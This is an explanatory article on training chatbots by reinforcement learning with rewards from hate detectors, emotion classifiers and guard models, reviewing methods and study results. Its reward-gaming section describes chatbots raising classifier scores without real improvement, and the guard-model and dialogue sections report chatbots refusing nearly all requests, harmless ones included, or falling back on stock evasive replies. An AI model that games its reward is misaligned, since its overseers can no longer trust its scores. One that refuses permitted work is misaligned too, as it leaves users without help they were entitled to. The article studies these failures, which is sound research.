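# Training chatbots with hate-detection and emotion rewards

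## How can a classifier's score train a chatbot?

A chatbot is a program that converses in text. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that takes the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The chatbot writes its reply by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the model to imitate human-written text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, some procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

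The reward can come from a classifier, a program that assigns a text a probability for each of several labels. A hate detector scores text for hate, toxicity or insult. An emotion classifier estimates what a writer feels or how a reply will make its reader feel, which researchers call emotion inference. Researchers hope these rewards will train a chatbot to insult people less often and respond to distress with some tact. Experiments began around 2019 with small recurrent networks. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were training large language models with rewards based on the simulated feelings of language models that play the user in a conversation.

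Researchers call the chatbot being trained the "policy", which is a probability distribution over replies, given the conversation so far. A classifier reward is a reward that developers compute from a classifier's output, such as one minus the probability that a reply is toxic.

### What imitation teaches

Imitation training raises the probability of whatever reply a person gave in the training data, good or bad. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trace toxic output to this stage, because the model learns to reproduce web text that contains threats, insults and racist abuse. Dialogue data have the same problem. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) attribute aggressive and offensive replies to training data from film scripts and online forums. They ran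 what they believed to be the first open-domain dialogue experiment with a toxicity reward.

Dull replies have another cause. A question such as "what did you do at the weekend?" has thousands of good answers, each of them rare, while "I don't know" can follow almost anything. Because the probability is spread over all the specific answers, the generic reply ends up more likely than any one of them. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) list the common complaints that imitation-trained systems are dull, generic, repetitive and short-sighted. They partly addressed the problem by discarding very short training replies and weakening the updates from replies made up of common words.

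A chatbot trained to imitate human writing can learn tactlessness from it, because a message telling a grieving friend "you'll get over it" counts as much as any other training example. Reinforcement learning can also penalize a reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes imitation as a token-by-token update towards given examples, whereas preference training works on the whole response and also supplies negative feedback about responses to avoid.

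### Why the score cannot simply flow back

An obvious shortcut would be to attach a hate detector to the end of the chatbot and backpropagate through both. Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn, calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the final error, then adjusts every parameter to reduce that error.

Training through the score's derivative works with images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, which slightly shifts the classifier's score. Text has no such in-between values. The chatbot computes smooth probabilities but then draws a single token from them. A tiny change in a parameter either leaves that token unchanged or replaces it with another. As long as the token stays the same, the score does too, so its derivative is zero and doesn't indicate how to improve the chatbot. Saleh and colleagues note that sampling does not preserve gradients.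 Li and colleagues blame the same obstacle for the slow progress in text of adversarial methods that had done well with images. Some researchers avoided it by giving the classifier the generator's internal vectors instead of its words, but an off-the-shelf hate detector takes words as input.

### One training step

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, needs no derivative from the classifier. Given a conversation x, the policy π samples a reply y. The classifier scores the reply, which yields the reward r(x, y). The program then subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the reward to expect in this conversation, and what remains is the advantage. A positive advantage leads to an update that raises the probability of y, and a negative one to an update that lowers it, more strongly the larger the advantage. In symbols:

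∇J(θ) ≈ [r(x, y) − b(x)] · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, J for the expected reward, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest.

The formula follows from the definition of expected reward, which is the sum over all replies of π(y | x) times r(x, y). The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of the expected reward is the average of r · ∇ log π over replies the policy produces. A single sampled reply gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average. The score enters only as a multiplier, so the classifier can be a black box. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all replies sum to one and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero, and a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

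For the baseline, Li and colleagues trained a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the conversation so far. Faal and colleagues used a method that takes less computation. The chatbot writes one more reply, taking the most probable token at each step, and the same classifier's score for that reply is the baseline. A sampled reply then gains probability only if it scores higher.

The method does not distinguish the tokens that helped a reply's score from those that hurt it. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, and every token gets the same multiplier. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know". The low reward makes all three words less likely, although "I" could also have begun "I am John". They addressed this by completing each partial reply five times and averaging the scores, which takes 100 further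 samples for a 20-token reply. In a conversation, credit must also be assigned across turns. Saleh and colleagues credit each reply with the rewards of later turns too, discounting each reward by a factor for every turn of delay.

This kind of training is also unstable. Li and colleagues used a classifier that scored how human a reply looked, and after a few hours their generator had become much worse at predicting real text. They thought that once every sampled reply scores badly, the generator can't learn from the rewards what a good reply looks like, and random sampling almost never produces one. They stabilized the training by mixing in ordinary imitation of human replies.

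### The KL penalty

Later work mostly keeps the chatbot close to human text by subtracting a penalty from the reward instead. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that a model can maximise expected reward by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This is true even with a perfect classifier, and with an imperfect one that text may be nonsense. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rewarded a language model with a sentiment classifier built for Amazon reviews. Without a penalty, the model produced runs of "easily easily easily".

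Their remedy, which they adapted from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, compares the policy with a frozen copy of the chatbot from before reinforcement learning. This copy is the reference model, written ρ below. The reward becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

The KL penalty lowers the reward for a reply that has become more probable than it was under the reference model and raises the reward for one that has become less probable. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The coefficient β controls how strongly the penalty discourages departure from the reference model. In their sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept adjusting β to hold the divergence at 10 nats (natural-logarithm units). Over a continuation of 24 tokens, that allows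 the policy to make a typical token about one and a half times as probable as before.

Ziegler and colleagues include the penalty term because it keeps some randomness in the output, holds the policy in the range where the reward is valid, and preserves coherence and topic, which a style reward does not measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, likewise describes the reference model as a language prior and a trust region, meaning a neighbourhood in which the reward can still guide training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that the penalty guards against the loss of abilities from earlier training.

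A bug in the code of Ziegler and colleagues showed how the two parts of the formula work together. It flipped the sign of the reward, which on its own would have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because the human labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote only that kind of text, whatever opening it was given. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished. The same bug in a system that uses a hate detector would presumably train a chatbot to write fluent hate speech.

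### Where training comes to rest

The penalised objective has an exact optimum, which Korbak and colleagues derive:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof rearranges the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula whether r comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. A hate detector can also supply r.

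As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to an upset user: a hurtful one with probability 0.5, a flat one with 0.4 and a kind one with 0.1. The classifier gives them rewards of −1, 0 and +1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the starting probabilities by about 0.37, 1 and 2.72, giving 0.184, 0.4 and 0.272. Dividing each by their sum, 0.856, gives the middle column of results below.

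| Reply | Reward | Before training | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | −1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Kind | +1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, the chatbot still gives the hurtful reply about one time in five, even though the classifier made no mistakes and training ran to completion. The flat reply becomes more likely than it was before training because its reward of 0 is higher than the starting average of −0.4. At β = 0.25, the chatbot nearly always gives the kind reply, and its divergence from the reference model is about 1.95 nats, up from about 0.26 at β = 1. No positive β reduces the probability of the hurtful reply to zero. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, since the formula depends only on their ratio.

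In the example, training stops at the optimum for β = 1 because all three replies there have the same penalised reward, about −0.16. The kind reply gets +1 minus a penalty of 1.16, and the hurtful one gets −1 plus a bonus of 0.84. No reply has an advantage over another, so the updates cancel. Real runs may stop short of this point. Ziegler and colleagues still measured a significant gap from the optimum after two million samples.

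### PPO and GRPO

Most experiments in this field use one of two refinements of REINFORCE. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced one of them, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO makes several passes over each batch of samples and removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, relative to the policy that produced the batch. It also trains a value function, a network that predicts the remaining reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

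*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of replies to the same message. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

PPO limits how far each update can move the chatbot from its most recent version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty is a separate restraint, based on the chatbot's overall distance from the reference model. Developers who train language models with PPO usually subtract this penalty from the reward at each token, whereas *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

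The use of the penalty is less settled in practice than in theory. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that open-source code implements it inconsistently and that there is little empirical work on the effects of these differences. Some recent training methods omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which uses mathematics problems whose answers are checked by a rule-based program. That precedent probably does not apply to hate and emotion rewards, because nonsense can score highly with a learned classifier far more easily than with a program that checks answers.

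### What the labels mean

The meaning of r depends on the labels people gave the classifier's training data, and the everyday meanings of those labels overlap.

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, and it can be politely worded. Toxicity is a broader term from the moderation of online comments. Faal and colleagues count threats, insults, obscenity, rudeness and disrespectful racist content as toxic, and the comment data of Saleh and colleagues have separate labels for identity hate, toxicity, obscenity, threats and insults. Offence depends on the reader, so the same sentence may offend one person and not another. Friends who swear at each other affectionately may produce text that counts as toxic without any hate or offence. "At least you have other children", said to a bereaved parent, is neither hateful nor obscene but can hurt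 badly. Its toxicity score, a hate detector's output between 0 and 1 where 1 means most likely toxic, would probably be low.

In this literature, sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. Emotion is more specific, since fear, grief and anger all count as negative sentiment but call for different replies. Saleh and colleagues started with DeepMoji, a network that predicts which emojis suit a text, and reduced its emotion-like output to one sentiment score. To be empathetic, a reply must recognise the feelings of the person it answers and respond to them fittingly.

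Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one begins "You'll be fine" and tells the person to stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and some rest. A sentiment classifier could well give a higher score to the blunt reply's cheerful opening than to the warm reply's sentence about stress, so rewarding positive sentiment is not the same as rewarding empathy.

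### Borrowed classifiers and preference models

Hate detectors and sentiment classifiers are usually built for some other purpose before developers use them to train chatbots. The alternative is a preference reward model, which developers train on people's choices between replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches by training language models to continue passages from novels in a positive and happy manner. They trained one model with the Amazon review classifier, using the log-odds of a positive review as the reward. For the other, labelers picked the best of four continuations of each passage, and the researchers used 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model to give the chosen text the highest score. Labelers preferred the output of the model trained with this reward model for 77 per cent of 1,024 passages.

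The margin is large, but the test favored the winner. The judges came from the same labeling company as the people whose choices had trained the reward model, and the paper calls this kind of evaluation perilous. The labelers were also told to treat offensive text as strongly negative, a rule not used to train the review classifier. The result is best understood as showing that a classifier of product reviews is a poor substitute for a reader of fiction. A hate detector trained on isolated comments may be similarly unsuited to scoring replies in a conversation.

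Preference models have their own weakness because the human labels they learn from are noisy. On the sentiment task, two labelers picked the same best continuation only 38 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Preference models also need new labels for each new aim, while an existing classifier can be reused without further labeling. Lambert lists three parts of current practice: instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Rewards can also come from a language-model judge, which developers prompt or train to score replies against stated criteria.

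### Filtering instead of training

A developer with a good hate detector could block the chatbot's bad replies without retraining it. The simplest filter draws a reply, discards it if the score is too high and draws again. Korbak and colleagues identify this as rejection sampling, another way of reaching a target distribution. In the example above, a filter that blocks the hurtful reply leaves the flat one with probability 0.8 and the kind one with 0.2, the same ratio as before. The filter needs two draws per reply on average, for as long as the chatbot runs.

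A graded filter that keeps each reply with a probability proportional to exp(r/β) produces the same distribution of replies as the trained optimum. At β = 0.25, the chatbot must generate about nine replies for every one it sends. Reinforcement learning does most of this computation once, during training, and the resulting model needs no classifier when it runs. Faal and colleagues describe methods between filtering and reinforcement learning, which don't change the model's parameters but alter the token probabilities as it writes, for instance by setting those of blocklisted words to zero.

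### Reward gaming

A plain filter lets a misjudged reply through about as often as the chatbot writes it, but training makes that reply more common, because the update depends only on the classifier's score. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, as when a chatbot of Saleh and colleagues learned to repeat one question. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real aim and treats over-optimisation as a standing danger. In the three-reply example, a fourth reply could be a meaningless string of compliments that the classifier mistakenly gives a reward of +3. If it starts with a probability of 0.001, taken from the flat reply's share, training at β = 1 raises its share to about 2 per cent, which a developer might not notice. At β = 0.25, the setting that had made the chatbot almost entirely kind,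 its share rises to about 97 per cent. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they allow a reward this large. A reward capped at +1, as a probability is, would have held the string to roughly 1 per cent even at β = 0.25.

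## How much does a hate-detection reward reduce hurtful replies?

Language models score much lower on toxicity after training with a reward from a hate detector. It is harder to tell how much of this drop a reader would notice, because the final scores usually come from the same detector or a closely related one.

### A classifier with six tasks

Hate detectors are known to flag harmless comments that merely mention a group people often attack. A model trained against such a detector could learn to avoid mentioning Muslims or gay people at all. Faal and colleagues tried to prevent this by teaching the classifier behind their reward to recognise identities as well as toxicity.

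Faal and colleagues took their data from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which in 2019 published about 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Each comment is labeled with the fraction of human raters who found it toxic. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, and as non-toxic only if none did. That gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments. It also excluded roughly 400,000 comments that only a minority of raters found toxic, and these borderline cases are probably the most useful for training a tactful chatbot.

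A single BERT network, a language model with 110 million parameters used mainly to classify text, learned six tasks, each with its own output layer. The first was to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones, and the second was to name the kind of toxicity, such as a threat, an insult or an identity attack. The other four were to recognise which gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation a comment mentions, using labels that exist for 405,130 of the comments. Only the output for the first task supplied the reward, which was positive for non-toxic text and negative for toxic text.

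Training on the extra tasks improved the classifier. When trained on toxicity alone, it caught 71 per cent of toxic comments, and 83 per cent of the comments it flagged were toxic. With all six tasks, these figures rose to 90 and 89 per cent. They cover all comments together, so they don't show whether false alarms fell for comments about particular groups, which was the reason for adding the identity labels. The researchers also didn't report training a language model against the simpler classifier, which would have shown how the labels affect the text it writes.

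The policy was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It learned by continuing sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains about 100,000 openings taken from web pages. About 22,000 of the openings are themselves toxic. The researchers trained the model with PPO and, like Ziegler and colleagues, kept adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target. Their target was 18 nats, which over 20 tokens lets a typical token become about two and a half times as probable as under the reference model. Without even this looser penalty, the model continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a few words about the government and then repeated the fragment "cour" until it reached the token limit.

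### Measuring the worst of twenty

The two standard toxicity metrics use Jigsaw's Perspective API to score the toxicity of 20 continuations of each prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 20 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Both metrics depend on the worst continuation, so they are much higher than the share of toxic text a user would see. If every prompt were equally risky and the continuations were independent, a toxicity probability of 0.70 would mean that about 6 per cent of continuations were toxic, and 0.04 would mean about 0.2 per cent.

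Those are the figures Faal and colleagues report for 2,000 toxic prompts before and after training. Expected maximum toxicity on the same prompts fell from 0.642 to 0.174. On 2,000 non-toxic prompts it fell from 0.357 to 0.118, and toxicity probability fell from 0.23 to 0.005. The best competing method, further pretraining on non-toxic text, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.487 and a toxicity probability of 0.45 on the toxic prompts. DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities using one model trained on toxic text and another trained on non-toxic text, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.684 on those prompts, worse than unmodified GPT-2. Other researchers have had clear improvements from DExperts, so the margin over it here may come partly from the test set-up.

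The researchers then gave the models neutral openings from Wikipedia about people of different groups. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a language model predicts the text, so a rise suggests less natural writing.

| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | After training | Perplexity, GPT-2 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.52 | 0.022 | 71 | 78 |
| Men | 0.43 | 0.020 | 73 | 76 |
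| European Americans | 0.37 | 0.018 | 84 | 83 |
| African Americans | 0.45 | 0.018 | 83 | 78 |
| Asian Americans | 0.37 | 0.034 | 81 | 79 |
| Latino Americans | 0.43 | 0.020 | 81 | 74 |
| Religions | 0.45 | 0.020 | 71 | 95 |

Toxicity fell steeply for every group, and the gap between African American and European American prompts closed. Toxicity fell least for Asian American prompts, which ended with almost twice the rate of most others, though the rate is low. More worryingly, perplexity for religion rose by a third. This would be expected if the model had learned to avoid ordinary religious vocabulary, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

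This experiment provides little evidence about conversation, which Faal and colleagues left to future work. The model finishes a sentence from a web page in 20 tokens and isn't replying to anyone, so it can't hurt someone by misjudging what they just said. The evaluation was also entirely automatic. Jigsaw provided both the comments that trained the reward and Perspective, the service that graded the results, so the reward and the service probably share some blind spots. Perspective is still commonly used to measure toxicity, even though Jigsaw is closing it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), for instance, uses it to report the share of toxic outputs, the single worst score and the average of the 50 worst.

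### A reward after every sentence

One score for a whole text doesn't show which part was toxic. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead scored the text so far after every sentence. Each sentence's reward is the toxicity score before it minus the score after it. If the score before the first sentence counts as zero, a three-sentence reply with running scores of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.42 would get rewards of −0.05, −0.35 and −0.02.

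| Sentence | Score so far | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Third | 0.42 | −0.02 |

The second sentence made the reply hurtful, so it gets nearly all the penalty. The usual reward for the same reply would be 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, given at the last token.

The sentence rewards add up to −0.42, exactly 1 less than the whole-text reward, and this difference is the same for every reply. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the optimum under the KL penalty, so unless training discounts later rewards, the two schemes have the same optimal chatbot and differ only in how easily training reaches it. With one final score, PPO's value function must learn from many samples which words tend to come before a bad result, whereas sentence rewards apply the −0.35 at the end of the sentence that caused it. The words of the third sentence are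 penalized little because the only reward that follows them is −0.02.

Wu and colleagues tested a whole-text reward and a sentence reward on GPT-2 Large, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, continuations of up to 48 tokens and Perspective as the classifier. They drew four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score and averaged it across prompts. Before training, the average was 0.192 and perplexity was 9.58. The whole-text reward reduced toxicity to 0.130 but raised perplexity to 11.75, while the sentence reward reduced toxicity to 0.081 with a perplexity of 9.77. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with the sentence reward, and perplexity stayed low. However, the sentence reward required a call to Perspective for every sentence.

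These averages aren't comparable with those of Faal and colleagues, who used the worst of 20 draws and a smaller model. Perspective also supplied both the reward and the final scores, a problem the Faal study partly avoided. A model could therefore have scored just as well by using insults that Perspective underrates. The comparison between the two rewards is more trustworthy than either average, because both models were scored with the same flawed tool.

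### Scoring replies in conversation

Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, ran the dialogue test that Faal and colleagues had postponed. They trained a 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot, and used three detectors to set the reward. Perspective checked each reply for explicit abuse, and a second classifier checked it for implied abuse. If their combined result was "not toxic", a third classifier scored the reply together with the conversation before it. The reward was −1 for a toxic reply and +1 for any other.

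The researchers used the third classifier because a harmless-looking reply, such as "I agree", can endorse a hateful message. To find messages that provoke toxic replies, they fed the chatbot 1.5 million comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. About 14 per cent drew a toxic reply, and the third classifier alone flagged a third of those replies. Some will have been false alarms, since its accuracy in testing was 87 per cent, but a reward that ignores the conversation probably misses many toxic replies.

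In the best run, the share of toxic replies to the test messages fell from 23.9 per cent to 4.9 per cent. That run trained on replies drawn at random from the chatbot's probabilities. A run on the same mix of messages that always took the most probable token reached only 10.9 per cent, perhaps because it tried fewer alternatives. Automatic scores for coherence and grammar rose slightly. Most of the learning took 10 to 20 passes through the training cycle, after which the chatbot began answering all sorts of messages with "I'm not sure what you're talking about" and a request for clarification. That stock reply would annoy most users, but it is safe and grammatical, so neither the reward nor the quality scores would penalise it much.

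### Rewarding what the reply leads to

In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) rewarded replies for their likely effects, because even a polite reply to a hateful comment can start a fight. The replies were counterspeech, which answers hate with arguments, facts or appeals to decency.

Two classifiers trained on Reddit conversations used a hateful comment and the reply to it to predict what would happen next. The first predicted how uncivil the following discussion would be and gave a reward of 2 for low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The second predicted what the hateful user would do and gave 2 for coming back without hate, 1 for staying away and 0 for coming back with more hate. The incivility measure is the square root of each user's number of uncivil comments, summed over users, so four uncivil comments count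 as 4 if they come from four people and as 2 if they come from one. A quarter of the same sum for civil comments is then subtracted.

The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with PPO and a KL penalty. They compared it with prompting, with fine-tuning on existing counterspeech, and with generating ten replies and keeping the one the outcome classifier rated highest. Two graduate assistants judged 50 replies from each of three methods without knowing which method had produced each one.

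| Method | Classifier predicts a civil aftermath | Assistants judge the reply effective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for counterspeech | 23% | – |
| Request that asks for low incivility | 54% | – |
| Same request, best of ten replies | 86% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on expert-written counterspeech | 23% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 72% |
| Replies written by crowdworkers | 27% | – |

The chatbot rewarded for civility also did well on the other outcome, non-hateful return. The second classifier predicted this outcome for 71 per cent of the chatbot's replies, up from 18 per cent with the plain request.

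The methods rank very differently on the table's two measures. The fine-tuned model had one of the lowest predicted outcomes and the highest human rating, while the best-of-ten method had the reverse. Its replies were often essays or letters, which the assistants thought unsuitable for Reddit. With 50 replies per method, the gap between 80 and 72 per cent is only four replies, and the assistants initially agreed on effectiveness in 64 per cent of cases. Still, their judgement suggests that a high predicted outcome is weak evidence of a good reply.

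The classifier's test results support the same conclusion. On held-out conversations, it picked the correct incivility level 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "medium". Its predictions of low incivility, which earn the full reward, were right about a third of the time. Hong and colleagues defend the classifier by citing an earlier finding that such models can usually predict which of two replies will lead to a more civil discussion. They did not post machine-written replies to real users, which they considered arguably unethical, so nobody knows how the people who wrote the hateful comments would have responded.

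Training also made the replies more alike. One reply that the assistants liked told a user that everyone deserves respect and that offensive language can cause harm, which would fit almost any hateful comment. When the researchers took a model already fine-tuned on crowdworkers' counterspeech and trained it for civility, its score for word variety fell so low that it rounds to zero. The model had apparently settled on nearly the same answer for every comment, and the classifier still predicted a civil aftermath only 30 per cent of the time.

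### Guard models as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have often replaced the hate detector with a guard model, a language model trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models usually cover hate along with other categories, such as violence, illegal acts and private information.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows what happens when a guard model provides the only reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a chatbot with 4 billion parameters, on requests designed to elicit harmful answers. A reply received a reward of 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured safety with two other models, WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, to avoid grading the chatbot with the model used to train it. The results below are for the chatbot with its visible reasoning switched off.

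| Reward | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to the larger Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard model only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Guard model plus helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Training with the first reward made the chatbot refuse nearly everything. Of the 2,210 test requests, 210 were harmless. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210, the chatbot must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones.

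The second reward starts from a helpfulness score that a preference reward model supplies. An unsafe reply can score at most −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal at most −5. The reward therefore favours refusing over doing harm, and a safe, useful answer over both. With this reward, the chatbot refused less often and was much safer than before training, although the larger Qwen model classified about one reply in seven as unsafe. In the version with visible reasoning, accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 55.9 to 51.2 per cent.

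Other recent systems combine rewards for the same reason. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a model that rewrites toxic sentences. Its reward combines a BERT classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic with a measure of how well it preserves the original meaning. Without the second part, the model could earn a high reward for any non-toxic sentence, even one unrelated to the original. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a system that rewrites risky requests before they reach a chatbot. WildGuard's safety score is one of its five rewards.

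The evidence from guard models on hurtful replies is indirect because the tests mostly concern chatbots that comply with dangerous requests. A cold answer to a grieving user would probably count as safe.

### Against preference training and prompting

A developer could also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity probability was 0.254 for the untrained model, 0.128 for DExperts, 0.044 for PPO and 0.026 for DPO. On this old model, both kinds of training reduced toxicity far more than DExperts, which steers the token probabilities. DPO's text was less varied than PPO's and had a higher perplexity, 21.6 against 14.3.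 The untrained model's perplexity was 25.6, so PPO had made the text more predictable, which can also mean duller. The choice between PPO and DPO depends on how much variety and fluency a developer will give up to reduce toxicity further.

Preference training is also prone to making chatbots too cautious. *QA-LIGN* (2025) built DPO pairs by preferring a safety-tuned model's answer to an uncensored model's, and found that smaller training batches could make the resulting model safer but considerably less helpful on innocuous requests. To handle this conflict between safety and helpfulness, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes learning separate models of helpfulness and harm from human preferences. The method maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, then tests whether the trained chatbot respects that limit. A hate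 detector could in principle supply the harm score.

Prompting needs no training. In the procedure from *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), the user asks for a non-toxic completion, then asks the model to evaluate the completion's toxicity and write a less toxic one. This relies on the model recognising toxicity, and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* found that models trained to follow instructions do this better than the base models they came from. In the counterspeech experiment, adding one clause to the prompt raised predicted civility from 23 to 54 per cent, more than half the improvement from reinforcement learning. A prompt is therefore the obvious thing to try first for a chatbot that already follows instructions.

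Even when training is necessary, reinforcement learning may be a slow way to use a guard model. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) told a model that a harmful request was harmful and that it should refuse. It then fine-tuned the model, without that instruction, on the answers that a guard model accepted, along with accepted answers to harmless requests. This made Qwen3-0.6B safer than reinforcement learning did (GRPO, with the guard's probability of "safe" as the reward), in about a seventh of the time and with comparable reasoning ability. The model still gave harmful answers to 40 per cent of the requests in one standard test, down from 68 per cent, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent.

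Lee and colleagues also prove that, of all the ways to make a model give only accepted replies, discarding the rejected ones changes the model least, as measured by KL divergence. In the earlier example of the upset user, blocking the hurtful reply changes the model by 0.69 nats, about a third of the change from training at β = 0.25. But filtering can't make the kind reply more likely relative to the flat one, as a graded reward does.

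## What do hate detectors miss, and whom do they misjudge?

Hate detectors make two kinds of error that weaken a reward based on their scores. They give some hurtful replies low toxicity scores, so training does nothing to make those replies rarer, and they give some harmless replies high scores, which teaches the chatbot to avoid harmless speech. Researchers have documented both errors well in detectors but have rarely studied how they affect chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.

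### Agreeing with a hateful remark

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured how often replies agree with offensive comments, which a reply can do without using a hateful word. For their dataset, ToxiChat, they chose 2,000 Reddit conversations so as to include many offensive comments. They added two replies to each conversation, one from DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, and one from the language model GPT-3. Five crowdworkers per conversation labeled which comments were offensive and which agreed with earlier ones.

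Of the human replies to offensive comments, 42 per cent agreed with the comment, compared with 13 per cent of replies to inoffensive ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users mostly avoid offensive comments unless they share the opinion. A chatbot that imitates Reddit picks up this pattern. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

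Removing bad words from the training data doesn't stop a chatbot from writing offensive replies. DialoGPT still wrote them after its developers had discarded threads that contained offensive phrases, though only 3 per cent of its offensive replies included profanity, against 66 per cent of those by Reddit users. In a separate test on 250 offensive threads, human judges found Blender, a chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversations, the least offensive of four systems, with 14 per cent of its replies rated offensive. But Blender also agreed with the offensive comment most often, in 26 per cent of its replies, many of which began with phrases like "I know right?"

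Training against a detector that reads only the reply can make such agreement more common. Suppose a chatbot responds to a racist joke with an insult 30 per cent of the time, with cheerful agreement 30 per cent of the time and with an objection 40 per cent of the time. The detector scores the insult near 1 and the other two near 0. With a small β, training nearly eliminates the insult, and the other two replies grow in proportion to their original shares, agreement to 43 per cent and objection to 57 per cent. The average toxicity score falls almost to zero, but the chatbot endorses the joke more often than before.

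Scoring the reply together with the conversation makes it possible to penalise the agreement, as Villate-Castillo and colleagues did with the third classifier in their reward. The ToxiChat results suggest that this is hard to do accurately. On replies, a BERT classifier given each comment alone reached an F1 score of 0.61, and a classifier built on DialoGPT and given the whole thread reached 0.67. (F1 combines the share of offensive comments a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The DialoGPT classifier also scored higher on opening comments, 0.74 against 0.60, although these have no earlier conversation. Much of the gain therefore probably came from DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit.

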